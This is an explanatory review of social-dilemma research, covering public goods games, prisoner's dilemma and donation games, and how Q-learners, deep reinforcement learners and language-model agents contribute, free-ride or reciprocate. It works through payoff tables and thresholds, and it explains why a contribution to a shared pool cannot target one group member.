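# Cooperation, reciprocity and helping among learning agents in public goods games and pairwise games

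## Social dilemmas, learning agents and the two kinds of game

A social dilemma is a situation in which people who each do what is best for themselves end up with less, as a group, than they could have had. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a tension between individual and collective rationality. Examples include a fishing fleet that empties its own waters and flatmates who all wait for somebody else to clean the kitchen. A person cooperates by giving something up in a way that benefits others, and defects by giving up nothing while still taking whatever the others provide.

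Economists, biologists and computer scientists study social dilemmas with simple games whose rules set the payoffs for every combination of choices. In a public goods game, members of a group contribute to a shared pool and each receives an equal share of it. In a pairwise game, one player's action directly affects the other player. Researchers now use both games to study learning agents, which are programs whose behaviour changes with experience. The choice of game matters when studying how an agent treats one particular other agent, because a contribution to a pool benefits all members equally.

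### The public goods game

Each of *N* players begins a round with an endowment of tokens and privately decides how many to pay into the pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a number *r* and splits the result equally among all players, including those who paid nothing. A player *i* who contributes *g* tokens therefore earns

$$\text{payoff}_i = \text{endowment} - g_i + \frac{r}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j$$

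The fraction *r*/*N* is the marginal per-capita return, which is the amount each player gets back from one token in the pool. The game is a social dilemma when *r* lies between 1 and *N*. The group as a whole gets back more than one token for each token contributed because *r* is above 1, but the contributor gets back less than one because *r* is below *N*, so a player always earns more by keeping a token.

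In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) used four players with 20 tokens each and a marginal per-capita return of 0.4, so *r* is 1.6. For simplicity, suppose each player contributes all their tokens or none.

| Contributors | Each contributor earns | Each free-rider earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
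| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

If all four contribute, the pool of 80 grows to 128 and everyone receives 32. If one player keeps their 20, the pool of 60 grows to 96 and each share is 24. That player ends with 44, while the other three have 24 each. Taking a share of the public good while contributing little or nothing is called free-riding.

A player who stops contributing gains 12 tokens no matter how many others contribute, so contributing nothing is a dominant strategy, but the group loses 12. If three players contribute and one does not, the contributors earn 24 each, more than the 20 they would get if nobody contributed. If two contribute, they earn 16 each. Du and colleagues define the minimum viable coalition size as the smallest number of cooperators who do better than they would if everyone defected. In this game it is three.

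In theory, selfish players contribute nothing at every *r* between 1 and *N*, but real people contribute more when the return is higher. van den Berg, Dewitte and colleagues (2020), in *How the incentive to contribute affects contributions*, had 648 people play ten rounds in groups of three, with new partners every round, at twelve marginal per-capita returns from 0.367 to 0.833. Average contributions rose steeply until the return reached about 0.55 and levelled off above 0.7, at around 63% of the endowment. They also fell over the rounds, from 38% to 17% at the lowest return. A contribution level is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the return, and this is worth remembering when the players are programs.

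### The prisoner's dilemma and the donation game

The prisoner's dilemma has two players, who each cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. These are the payoffs in Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, with your own payoff first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
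| You defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player always earns more by defecting, getting 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But two defectors get 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each. Leibo and colleagues distinguish two motives for defecting. Greed is the wish to exploit a partner who cooperates, and fear is the wish to avoid being exploited by one who defects. Either motive is enough to create a social dilemma, and the prisoner's dilemma has both.

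In the donation game a player may pay a cost *c* to give the other a larger benefit *b*:

| | Partner gives | Partner does not give |
|---|---|---|
| You give | *b* − *c*, *b* − *c* | −*c*, *b* |
| You do not give | *b*, −*c* | 0, 0 |

*Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* illustrates a social dilemma with two people who each produce a blood factor that the other lacks. Receiving blood is worth much more than the nuisance of giving it, but each person would rather receive without giving.

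The donation game is a special case of the prisoner's dilemma. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, adding one to every payoff gives the prisoner's dilemma table above. Some other versions cannot be reduced to a single benefit and cost. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* uses payoffs of €3 each for mutual cooperation, €1 each for mutual defection, and €5 for a defector and €0 for a cooperator when the two meet. Defecting then gains €2 against a cooperator but only €1 against a defector, so no single cost *c* fits. The donation game is better suited to studying how one agent treats another, because a player's payoff is what it received minus what it spent.

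A public goods game with two players is a donation game in which each token contributed lowers the giver's payoff by 1 − *r*/2 and raises the partner's by *r*/2. With a third player, the two games differ because each token benefits two other players at once.

### One round or many

In a one-shot game, the players do not expect to play together again. Fehr and Gächter apply the term even when people play ten rounds, provided that their partners keep changing. In their "Stranger" condition, they reshuffled 24 people into new groups of four each round, and the chance of meeting the same three people in the next round was below 0.05 percent. In their "Partner" condition, the same four people stayed together throughout.

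Playing repeatedly with the same partner changes the incentives. In the prisoner's dilemma table, defecting against a cooperator earns one extra point in the current round. If the partner responds by defecting from then on, both players settle at 1 point per round instead of 3. Whether the extra point is worth this loss depends on how many rounds remain.

If selfish players know which round is the last, they defect in it because they have nothing to lose. Since defection in the last round is then certain, they also have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Theorists avoid this problem with a continuation probability, a fixed chance that the game goes on after each round, so no player can be sure which round is the last. The expected number of rounds is 1 divided by (1 − the continuation probability), which is ten at 0.9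 and a hundred at 0.99. Repetition of this kind makes cooperation possible for selfish players, but not certain. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* explains that mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium (a set of choices from which no single player gains by departing) of a donation game played once, whereas the repeated game can also have cooperative equilibria.

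Experiments with language models use widely different continuation probabilities. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of mechanisms that might sustain cooperation, tests 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tells its agents that another round is 99% likely. An agent that defects in *CoopEval* and cooperates in *The Memory Curse* can still be consistent, because future rounds are worth far more when the game is so likely to continue.

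### Kinds of learning agent

The simplest learning agent keeps a table. Each row is a state, meaning whatever the agent perceives before it acts, such as both players' last moves. Each column is an action. The entry, or Q-value, is the agent's running estimate of the long-run payoff from taking that action in that state. The method is tabular Q-learning, and Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, give its update rule:

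$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\text{payoff} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here *s* is the current state, *a* the chosen action and *s′* the state that follows. The learning rate α sets how far one new experience shifts the old estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random.

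In the four-player game, an agent with α = 0.1 and γ = 0 starts with a table of zeros. If the other three players contribute, one round of contributing raises its estimate for contributing to 3.2, while one round of keeping its tokens raises its estimate for keeping to 4.4. Because the agent counts only immediate payoffs, it has good reason to drift towards free-riding.

Zheng and colleagues report that in most Q-learning studies of public goods games, the agent's state (the information it can base its choice on) includes only its own previous action. Such an agent cannot respond directly to what the others did in the last round. Their behaviour influences its choices slowly, through the payoffs that update its Q-table. If the agent shows no reciprocity, the reason may be the designers' choice of state.

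A table of Q-values is impractical for an agent that sees a game as a screen of pixels, so deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network. Leibo and colleagues' agents used such a network to estimate Q-values. In policy-gradient methods, the network instead outputs a probability for each action, and training adjusts its weights to make actions with higher long-run returns more probable. REINFORCE is the basic version of this approach. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how much each update can change the agent's behaviour. *MAPPO-LCR* (2025) applies a multi-agent version of PPO to spatial public goods games, in which agents play with their neighbours.

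When several reinforcement learners of any kind play the same game, each one's improvement changes the environment in which the others are learning. Du and colleagues discuss this problem as non-stationarity. An agent's estimate of the payoff from cooperating may become inaccurate as its partners learn.

Language-model agents, by contrast, are trained beforehand, and most of these experiments leave their weights unchanged. A program gives the model a prompt containing the rules and the record of past rounds, then extracts a move from its reply. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) runs a public goods game among three agents this way. Anything such an agent learns during play is held in the prompt and is lost if the experimenter deletes the history. *The Memory Curse* varies the amount of history from no past rounds to 80.

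The word "learning" covers two processes that support different conclusions. When a reinforcement learner cooperates after millions of steps, the game's payoffs have shaped that behaviour, and a researcher can change the payoffs and train again. A language model that contributes generously in round one has not yet received any payoff, so its generosity comes from its earlier training or the wording of the prompt.

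Including a history in the prompt also does not guarantee that the agent will use it. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five production models in a threshold version of the public goods game. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 per round for ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, all six lose their savings with probability *p*. Four of the five models contributed about an equal share of the target at every positive *p*, and four also contributed when *p* was zero and contributing could only reduce their own payoff. No model settled on contributing nothing when it played with scripted partners whose behaviour made every contribution a loss.

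The instructions explain some of this. The basic prompt hinted at the equal split twice, and telling the agents that only their own cash mattered eliminated most of the zero-risk contributions. But deleting the moral wording alone changed little. When asked separately, several models could identify which strategy paid better at a given risk, yet they went on contributing as before. The models in the study learned little between the first and tenth rounds, but they included variants without a reasoning mode, so the result may not carry over to stronger models.

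Some systems learn both during training and during play. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) trains a sequence model, a network that predicts what comes next in a record of play. The model trains first on 200,000 repeated prisoner's dilemma games between random table-based agents, then on the agent's own games. During play, the agent infers from the history what sort of partner it faces, and simulates 15 rounds ahead before it moves.

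### Words for how agents treat one another

*Conditional cooperation* means contributing more when others have contributed more. Experimenters measure it by asking people how much they would contribute at each possible average contribution by the rest of the group. *The determinants of trust* uses the slope of their answers as the measure. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* (Weber, Weisel and Gächter, 2018) used a similar method and classed 48.9% of participants in its first study as conditional cooperators and 26.6% as free-riders, who would contribute nothing whatever the others did.

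*Direct reciprocity* means treating a partner according to how that partner treated you. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. *Indirect reciprocity* means treating someone according to how they treated others, which you know from observation or their reputation. A conditional cooperator in a public goods game may be responding only to the group average, so conditional cooperation is weaker evidence of reciprocity towards particular individuals than it seems.

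*Helping* means giving up some of one's own payoff to benefit a particular other agent, and an *attack* lowers a particular other agent's payoff. A *targeted action* changes the payoff of one chosen agent and no one else, apart from any payoff the actor gives up to take it. In Gathering, one of the two video-game-like worlds that Leibo and colleagues built, two players collect apples and can fire a beam at each other. Two hits remove a player for a while. Firing earns nothing directly, but removing the other player leaves the apples to the attacker, so frequent firing can be a way to get more apples as easily as a sign of hostility.

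In experiments with a *group-only design*, agents can affect each other only through the shared pool, as in the basic public goods game. Adding a second stage in which players pay to punish one another takes a game out of this class. In a *pairwise design*, an agent acts separately towards each partner. Either design can include a *probe partner*, which follows a fixed, known strategy and is used to test how a trained agent responds. Huynh and colleagues used scripted players in this way, but with models that had not been trained on the game.

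### From the economics laboratory to learning agents

Experimental economists devised the public goods game, played with real money, to test the theory that selfish people would underpay for goods from which nobody can exclude them, such as street lighting. Van den Berg and colleagues recount that by 1994 Isaac, Walker and Williams had compared groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. Groups of 4 and 10 contributed at similar rates, and at low marginal per-capita returns the big groups contributed more. The prediction was partly right, since between 53 and 75 percent of people in Fehr and Gächter's basic game contributed nothing in the last round, but the share reached that level only after ten rounds.

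Biologists and physicists simulated the same game, often on a grid, with players who copied the strategies of more successful neighbours. Zheng and colleagues describe a recent shift in that field from copying to Q-learning, partly because the results of imitation models repeatedly differed from those of experiments on people. Researchers in deep reinforcement learning came to social dilemmas separately. Leibo and colleagues objected that a payoff table represents cooperation as a single choice, when in life it is a long series of actions that an agent has to learn to carry out, and they built Gathering to model it that way. Researchers experimenting with language models have tended to return to the economists' version, whose written instructions fit easily into a prompt.

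## What learning agents do in public goods games

Most experiments on learning agents in public goods games measure how much the agents contribute. Researchers track contributions over the rounds and vary the multiplier *r*, the group size *N* or the information the agents receive. If they enlarge the group without changing *r*, the marginal per-capita return also falls, and this may be why contributions drop. The results also depend on when researchers measure, because contributions can collapse and recover, or look stable for a long time before they disappear.

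### How a Q-learner comes to contribute or keep its tokens

In the four-player game with a marginal per-capita return of 0.4, a Q-learner that observes nothing about past rounds and counts only immediate payoffs has two entries in its Q-table, one for contributing and one for keeping. If it tries both actions often enough while the others behave steadily, its estimate for keeping ends up 12 tokens higher than its estimate for contributing, and it stops contributing.

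But the others are learning too, and an agent updates only the entry for the action it has just taken. Suppose all four have been contributing, so their entries for contributing are near 32. They try keeping only occasionally, through random exploration. Each trial earns 44, so the entry for keeping climbs slowly until it passes 32 and the agent switches. If the others switch at about the same time, everyone now earns 20. The entry for keeping falls quickly because the agent now updates it nearly every round, while the entry for contributing, which it rarely updates, stays high for a while. When the entry for keeping drops below the entry for contributing, the agents go back to contributing.

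*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) analyses this effect for two Q-learners in a one-shot donation game. Each agent updates its value estimate for its preferred action more often than for the other action, so the agents can settle where the two estimates are equal and each cooperates part of the time. The game also has an equilibrium in which both always defect. The analysis doesn't cover a shared pool, but public goods experiments commonly use the same update rule.

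Mintz and Fu (2024), in *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas*, found a case where agents contributed against their self-interest. They simulated groups of five Q-learners with no information about past rounds. The agents were more likely to choose actions they valued more highly, and a parameter called temperature set how random the choice was. The marginal per-capita return was 0.9, so keeping a token always earned 0.1 more than contributing it. Yet after 500 rounds, agents with a high learning rate and little concern for the future contributed 85% of the time. At the same temperature, an agent that had correctly learned the 0.1 difference would contribute only about 45% of the time.

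Mintz and Fu suggest that this happens because an agent's payoff depends mostly on the other four players. Its own decision changes its payoff by 0.1, while each other player's decision changes it by 0.9, so the small advantage of keeping is hard to detect. They also describe a self-reinforcing cycle at low temperatures, in which agents repeat whichever action has paid best so far. When the return was raised to 1.1, which made contributing better for the individual, agents contributed at a similar level. A high contribution level therefore doesn't show that learners have overcome a social dilemma, since they may not have learned that free-riding pays slightly more. This explanation is much less plausible at a return of 0.4, where keeping a token gains 0.6.

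As Mintz and Fu raised the temperature, which makes agents' choices more random, contributions first increased and then moved towards 50%, the level at which agents choose at random. In other simulations, the offspring of agents with higher payoffs replaced other agents. Depending on the pool's payoff rule, these populations evolved towards high, low or intermediate levels of exploration.

### Learners that can observe their group

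A Q-learner can have a stronger incentive to contribute if it observes what others did and takes future payoffs into account, because contributing now may lead to a situation in which it earns more next round. Two studies from 2024 explain how this happens.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, placed 10,000 agents on a square grid, where each started a public goods game with its four nearest neighbours. Before acting, an agent observed only whether more than half, exactly half or fewer than half of those neighbours were contributors. With Q-learning, contributions survived once the multiplication factor *r* exceeded about 3.29, a marginal per-capita return of 0.66. When agents instead copied neighbours who earned more, contributions survived only once *r* reached about 4.59.

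At the start, roughly half the agents contribute and free-riders earn more, so the agents learn to keep. Before long most of them have mostly free-riding neighbours. At *r* = 3.32, just above the threshold, such an agent faces these payoffs:

| Contributing neighbours | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.34 | 0 |
| One | 0.33 | 0.66 |

Keeping pays more in both rows. But if the agent keeps when one neighbour is contributing, the neighbourhood tends to fall back to the first row, where nobody earns anything. An agent that values future payoffs learns that contributing sometimes avoids this. Its estimates of the two actions' values stay close, and which one is higher changes from time to time, so it mostly keeps and occasionally contributes. The contributors are scattered over the grid, whereas under imitation they survive in clusters that protect them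 from free-riders.

Contributions disappeared when Zheng and colleagues made the agents learn too fast or give too little weight to future rewards. Their study supports the claim that patient learners with some information about their neighbours can sustain contributions at returns where imitators cannot. It gives less reason to expect high contributions from such learners, since most of them still free-ride just above the threshold.

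In *Cooperation in Public Goods Games*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) placed each agent in five overlapping groups of five. The agent chose separately in each group whether to contribute, and could base each choice on its own last action in that group and how many others had contributed. Contributions were absent below a marginal per-capita return of about 0.534, moderate from there to about 0.803, and high above that. With five players, these thresholds correspond to an *r* of roughly 2.7 and 4.0.

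Li and colleagues traced the first threshold to turn-taking. Suppose that one other member contributed last round and the agent did not. The agent can keep again, in which case the group returns to a state where nobody contributes and everyone earns zero. Or it can contribute while the other member keeps, after which the two exchange roles every round. Contributing alone pays *r*/*N* − 1, which is a loss, and free-riding on one contributor pays *r*/*N*. With a discount factor γ, alternating is better than earning nothing if

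$$\left(\frac{r}{N}-1\right)+\gamma\,\frac{r}{N}>0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \frac{r}{N}>\frac{1}{1+\gamma}$$

With the agents' γ of 0.9, the formula gives a threshold return of 0.526. Correcting for random exploration raises this to 0.531, very close to the 0.533 in the simulation. Patience matters because at γ = 0 the return would have to exceed 1, and contributing would then benefit an agent even in a single round.

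Li and colleagues describe this behaviour as repaying kindness. The pattern resembles reciprocity, but an agent that only counts contributors will respond the same way no matter who contributed.

In the middle region, contributions fell rapidly after about 10,000 steps and then recovered, while in the high region they dipped only slightly before rising. Li and colleagues ran their simulations for ten billion steps before measuring. Anyone who had stopped during the collapse would have concluded that these agents couldn't cooperate. Their abstract calls both transitions abrupt, but their analysis of the first finds that contributions rise gradually from zero. Crossing that first threshold lets some contributions survive but leaves the group far from full cooperation.

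The middle region also developed a chessboard pattern, in which agents that often contributed alternated with neighbours that rarely did. Li and colleagues infer that this uneven division of labour raises total contributions in the middle region and lowers them above the second threshold.

Here are the two studies' thresholds side by side:

| Agents | What guides their choice | Return at which contributions appear |
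|---|---|---|
| Imitators, Zheng and colleagues | Payoffs of neighbours | 0.92 |
| Q-learners, Zheng and colleagues | Whether contributors or free-riders were more numerous | 0.66 |
| Imitators, Li and colleagues | Payoffs of other agents | 0.96 |
| Q-learners, Li and colleagues | Own last action and number of other contributors | 0.53 |

Li and colleagues gave agents better information and also let them act differently in each group, so either change could explain the lower threshold in the last row.

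Zheng and colleagues added the option to stay out of the game and collect a fixed income of 1. Contributions then appeared from *r* = 2.02, and free-riders never made up more than about a fifth of the population. Part of this improvement comes from a change in the game, because agents that stay out make the group smaller, which raises the return for those who remain. At *r* = 2.11, if only two players take part, each gets back 1.055 for every token contributed, so contributing beats free-riding and the two players no longer face a dilemma.

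In this version, contributions fell as *r* rose from 2.13 to 2.50, even though a higher *r* makes the pool more generous. Zheng and colleagues found that agents in this range wavered between free-riding and staying out, which made their neighbours' surroundings less predictable and weakened the influence of future rewards.

### What followed from 2025

Some later work replaced the tables with neural networks and also changed the agents' objective. *MAPPO-LCR* adds a reward for local cooperation, and *TUC-PPO* (2025) constrains learning by the team's utility. These methods may be useful for getting agents to contribute, but the resulting contribution levels partly reflect the added objective, so they are poor evidence about learners that pursue only their own payoff.

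Herings, Michaelides and Seel (2026), in *Algorithmic Learning in Local and Global Public Goods Games*, tested whether the cooperation that Q-learners reach is stable. They compared a global game, where an agent's reward depends on everyone's contributions, with a local one, where it depends only on its neighbours' contributions. The learned strategies almost never passed the most demanding test, which required every agent to be doing the best it could after any possible history of play. A moderate share of the global games passed the weaker test of Nash equilibrium, but many of the local games failed even the weakest test.

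The Q-learners typically became conditional cooperators that punished free-riding moderately, which in a plain repeated public goods game means contributing less for a time. They coordinated on such strategies more easily in the global game and cooperated more there, whereas learning by imitation leads to less cooperation in the global game. Herings and colleagues provide good evidence that independent learners can arrive at conditional cooperation without anyone designing it into them. However, their equilibrium tests show that in many runs some agent could still have gained by behaving differently, so a cleverer newcomer might exploit such a group.

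In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in the All-or-Nothing Public Goods game on Networks*, Meylahn (2025) used a simpler learner that keeps a running average of its neighbours' behaviour. He proved that the process always ends with either everyone or nobody contributing forever. But in simulations on complex networks, mixtures of contributors and free-riders seemed to settle long before the process had finished. Agents on denser networks contributed less, which Meylahn takes as a reason to encourage smaller, local interactions. Herings and colleagues, by contrast, found more cooperation in the global game. The two studies use different games and learners, so neither supports a general rule about whether small groups cooperate better.

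*Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026) shows that a full pool doesn't guarantee that the group is well off. Zhang and Zhao put 448 permanent contributors and 192 permanent free-riders on a ring of 64 locations. Contributors produced a resource that everyone nearby consumed, and crowding harmed all agents. The agents learned only whether to stay or move left or right.

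| Who learned where to move | Total welfare |
|---|---|
| Nobody (random movement) | 2,199 |
| Free-riders only | 2,205 |
| Contributors only | 1,759 |
| Both, at the same rate | 1,977 |
| Both, contributors four times as fast | 1,783 or 1,599, depending on the rates |

Contributors learned to move towards locations with more of the resource and crowded together. When only they learned, the total benefit from the resource rose slightly, from 2,998 to 3,066, but losses from crowding rose from 352 to 858. To test whether the attraction to richer locations caused the crowding and lower welfare, Zhang and Zhao summarised the learned behaviour as a simple movement rule and then removed its preference for richer neighbouring locations. The clusters disappeared, and welfare returned to about the level of random movement.

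An agent's reward included the crowding it suffered but not the crowding it caused, so Zhang and Zhao added a toll during training for the discomfort each agent imposed on others. Welfare rose to 2,203 when both types learned at the same rate, and to 2,038 when only contributors learned. Without the toll, further training in the equal-rate case eventually lowered average welfare to 1,587. These experiments show that agents pursuing their own rewards can make a group worse off while total production stays the same, so contributions alone are an incomplete measure of collective success. The experiments can't show whether agents learn to contribute.

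### Language models in groups of three

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* extends FAIRGAME, a program for running games between language models, to a public goods game with three players. In each of ten rounds, an agent contributes 10 units or keeps them. Its prompt states when the game will end and lists what every player did in earlier rounds. The multiplier is 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9, so an agent that contributes loses 6.33, 3.33 or 0.33 units after it receives its share of its own contribution. The players were copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o or Mistral Large, given instructions in English or Vietnamese and cooperative or selfish personalities.

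Contributions were generally higher at higher multipliers. They began at around 40 to 60% and declined over the game, more steeply in Vietnamese. By the last rounds the three agents usually made the same choice, mostly to keep rather than contribute. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* treats this as end-game behaviour, which is plausible because the agents knew the number of rounds. But people's contributions also fall before the final round, and the study had no comparison group that didn't know when the game would end, so it can't separate a response to the deadline from a response to earlier free-riding.

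The assigned personality had a very large effect on contributions. Agents with selfish instructions contributed about 2% of the time with Claude 3.5 Haiku, 1% with Mistral Large and never with GPT-4o, so an average over both personalities depends heavily on how many agents received each one. Agents with cooperative instructions continued to make different choices from one another for longer, and late in the game some still contributed while others did not. GPT-4o agents with cooperative instructions contributed much more in English than in Vietnamese, whereas Mistral Large behaved almost identically in the two languages.

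Each curve averages only six to ten games, so small differences between models deserve little weight. There is firmer evidence that these models respond to the return and to their instructions, and that a group of them doesn't maintain its initial level of contribution when the agents know the game lasts ten rounds. The study also trained a classifier to recognise strategies such as tit-for-tat, but applied it only to two-player games. For groups of three, the study measured whether agents made similar choices, but didn't identify whom they were responding to.

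### Language models with unconditional contributors

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, used larger groups to test whether a few generous members could stop the decline. Ten agents each started with 10 tokens and played ten rounds. Each round, every agent chose what share of its current wealth to contribute. The pool tripled and each agent received a tenth of it, so the marginal per-capita return was 0.3.

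Some groups included one or two "anchoring agents", scripts that always contributed everything. In public sessions the agents saw each member's contribution, and in anonymous sessions they saw only the group average. Hu and colleagues told half the groups that the game would last ten rounds and the other half that it would continue indefinitely. They ran every combination of these conditions three times with each of GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, for a total of 108 sessions and 972 agents, not counting the scripts.

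In groups without anchoring agents, the average contribution typically started at around 55% of wealth and then declined. The estimated baseline decline was 3.1 percentage points per round. One anchoring agent almost cancelled this decline, and two turned it into a rise of about 1.2 points per round. Making contributions public had roughly the same effect as adding one anchoring agent. Among the models, GPT-4.1 began with the highest contributions but reduced them fastest, while Gemini-2.5-Flash was the most likely to increase its contributions as the game went on.

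Agents carried their wealth from each round into the next, which changes what these results mean. If all ten had always contributed everything, each would have finished with 590,490 tokens, compared with 10 if nobody had ever contributed. An agent that contributes a token loses 0.7 tokens in that round but makes each of the other nine agents 0.3 tokens richer. If those nine keep contributing half of their wealth, the first agent gets back an extra 0.41 tokens in the next round and 0.75 in the round after that, which together are more than the 0.7 it lost.

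In any single round, including the last, keeping everything still earns the most. But in the early rounds, an agent that cares only about its own final wealth can have good reason to contribute. Anchoring agents strengthen this reason because they put everything they receive back into the pool. The rise in contributions could therefore come from self-interest, from copying the anchoring agents or from conditional cooperation, and we can't tell which from the contribution levels alone.

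Hu and colleagues tried to separate these motives by asking each agent what it expected the others to contribute. Agents in groups with two anchoring agents underestimated the others' contributions by about 5 percentage points more than agents in groups without them. They also contributed about 4 points less relative to their own expectations, which Hu and colleagues interpret as strategic free-riding by agents that felt safer.

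A simpler possibility is that the measure records a drop in generosity even when an agent's behavior hasn't changed. Suppose every ordinary agent always contributes 50%. Adding two scripts that contribute 100% raises the average contribution of the other nine players from 50% to 61%. An ordinary agent that noticed this would expect more from the group, so its unchanged 50% would fall below its expectation and count as less generous.

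After the tenth round, Hu and colleagues had each agent play one more game with nine strangers and no anchoring agents. They deleted the record of play and kept only the agent's last summary of its beliefs. Earlier play with anchoring agents made no significant difference to contributions overall. DeepSeek-V3 contributed about 4 of its 10 tokens, Gemini-2.5-Flash remained highly generous and GPT-4.1 contributed very little. The exception was GPT-4.1 after public sessions with two anchoring agents. It kept up higher contributions in that case, but only six sessions combined those conditions.

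Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents had complied with their surroundings without adopting a cooperative norm. The result fits that reading, but a conditional cooperator that met strangers and knew nothing about them would also be expected to behave this way. Deleting the record also removed most of what the agents had learned during the game. The experiment reasonably supports the claim that a few unconditional contributors can keep a group of language models contributing while those contributors are present, at least in a game where wealth accumulates. It provides no evidence that the effect usually continues without them.

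## Why a contribution to a group cannot be directed at one member

In Hu and colleagues' public sessions, every agent could see which of the other nine players were contributing. An agent could respond to one free-rider by contributing less, but this would lower all nine players' payoffs by the same amount.

A player chooses only how much to contribute, and the game divides the pool equally, so each extra token raises every other player's payoff by *r*/*N*, regardless of who they are or what they have done. The player can base its contribution on anything it knows, including how one particular member behaved, but it can't limit the effect to that member. Somebody who sees only the contributions therefore can't tell whether a player was trying to help one member, retaliate against another, be generous to everyone or serve its own interests.

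*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) uses a public goods game in which the pool multiplies contributions by 5 and returns half a token to contributors for each token they put in. Every round, a language model replies with a whole number from 0 to 20 and a reason of at most 12 words. The model could name another player in its reason, but it cannot send that player more or fewer tokens than the rest.

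### Retaliation that looks like greed

Suppose Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan play the four-player game with 20 tokens each and a marginal per-capita return of 0.4. Everyone except Dan contributes all their tokens, so Ann, Bob and Carol earn 24 each while Dan earns 44. Ann punishes Dan by contributing nothing in the next round. The pool shrinks from 60 tokens to 40, and each player's share of the multiplied pool falls from 24 to 16. Dan loses 8 tokens, but Bob and Carol also lose 8 each, although they did nothing wrong. Ann gains 12, because she keeps her 20 tokens and loses only 8 from her share.

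Now suppose the game also let Ann pay 3 tokens to take 9 from one player of her choice. Here is what each player would earn:

| | Before | Ann stops contributing | Ann fines Dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 24 | 36 | 21 |
| Dan | 44 | 36 | 35 |
| Bob and Carol, each | 24 | 16 | 24 |
| Group total | 116 | 104 | 104 |

Both responses cost the group 12 tokens in total, but the fine takes nothing from Bob and Carol. It also costs Ann 3 tokens, whereas she profits when she stops contributing. A selfish player who didn't care what Dan had done would stop contributing too, so we can't distinguish Ann's retaliation from greed. The fine shows that she acted against Dan, but it doesn't settle her motive, since she may hope that he will start contributing, which would earn her 8 tokens a round.

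When Ann stops contributing, the other three players lose 24 tokens in total, and 16 of those are lost by the bystanders, Bob and Carol. In a group of *N*, the bystanders' share of the harm is (*N* − 2)/(*N* − 1), which is two-thirds with four players, eight-ninths with ten and 98/99 with a hundred. A withdrawal therefore resembles punishment of one person less as the group grows.

Researchers who run experiments on people have described the same problem. Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009), in *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation*, used a game with the same numbers as Ann's. They point out that if I contribute less because one person did, my action "harms everyone in the group". Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues, in *Think global, act local*, write that "targeted reciprocity is impossible in group interactions". Both teams also let people act towards particular members, and contributions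 held up better.

Sigmund, in *Punish or perish?*, imagines a group with a cooperator and a cheater and asks, "whom do you reciprocate with?" He also mentions the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in the 1960s that self-interested people won't pursue their group's interest unless somebody directs incentives at them individually.

Some researchers emphasise a different difficulty, that of knowing who did what. Szolnoki and Perc write in *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation* (2011) that group interactions "tend to blur the trails of those who defect". Perc similarly argues in *Does strong heterogeneity promote cooperation by group interactions?* (2011) that reciprocity is harder in groups because players must keep track of so many others. A computer can easily solve that problem. For example, the program behind *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* records every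 player's action and payoff in every round. But a better record wouldn't help Ann punish Dan alone, because she already knows that he is the free-rider.

### What a contribution reveals about motives

We can work out exactly how much a contribution reveals about a player's attitudes to the others. Suppose a player *i* gives each other player *j* a weight *w*. A weight of 1 means that *i* cares about *j*'s payoff as much as its own, 0 means indifference, and a negative weight means that *i* would give something up to make *j* worse off. If the player considers only the current round, it contributes when

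$$\frac{r}{N}\sum_{j\neq i} w_j \;>\; 1-\frac{r}{N}$$

The left side is the value that the player places on what the others receive from one token, and the right side is what the player loses on that token after getting their own share back. In Ann's game, the condition is that her three weights add up to more than 1.5. She contributes if she gives each of the others a weight of 0.6, or if she gives Bob and Carol 1 each and is indifferent to Dan. She also contributes if she gives Bob and Carol 1.2 each and Dan −0.5, which means that she dislikes Dan but still gives him 8 tokens every round. An observer can infer from her contribution that her weights add up to more than 1.5, but not how they are divided among the other players.

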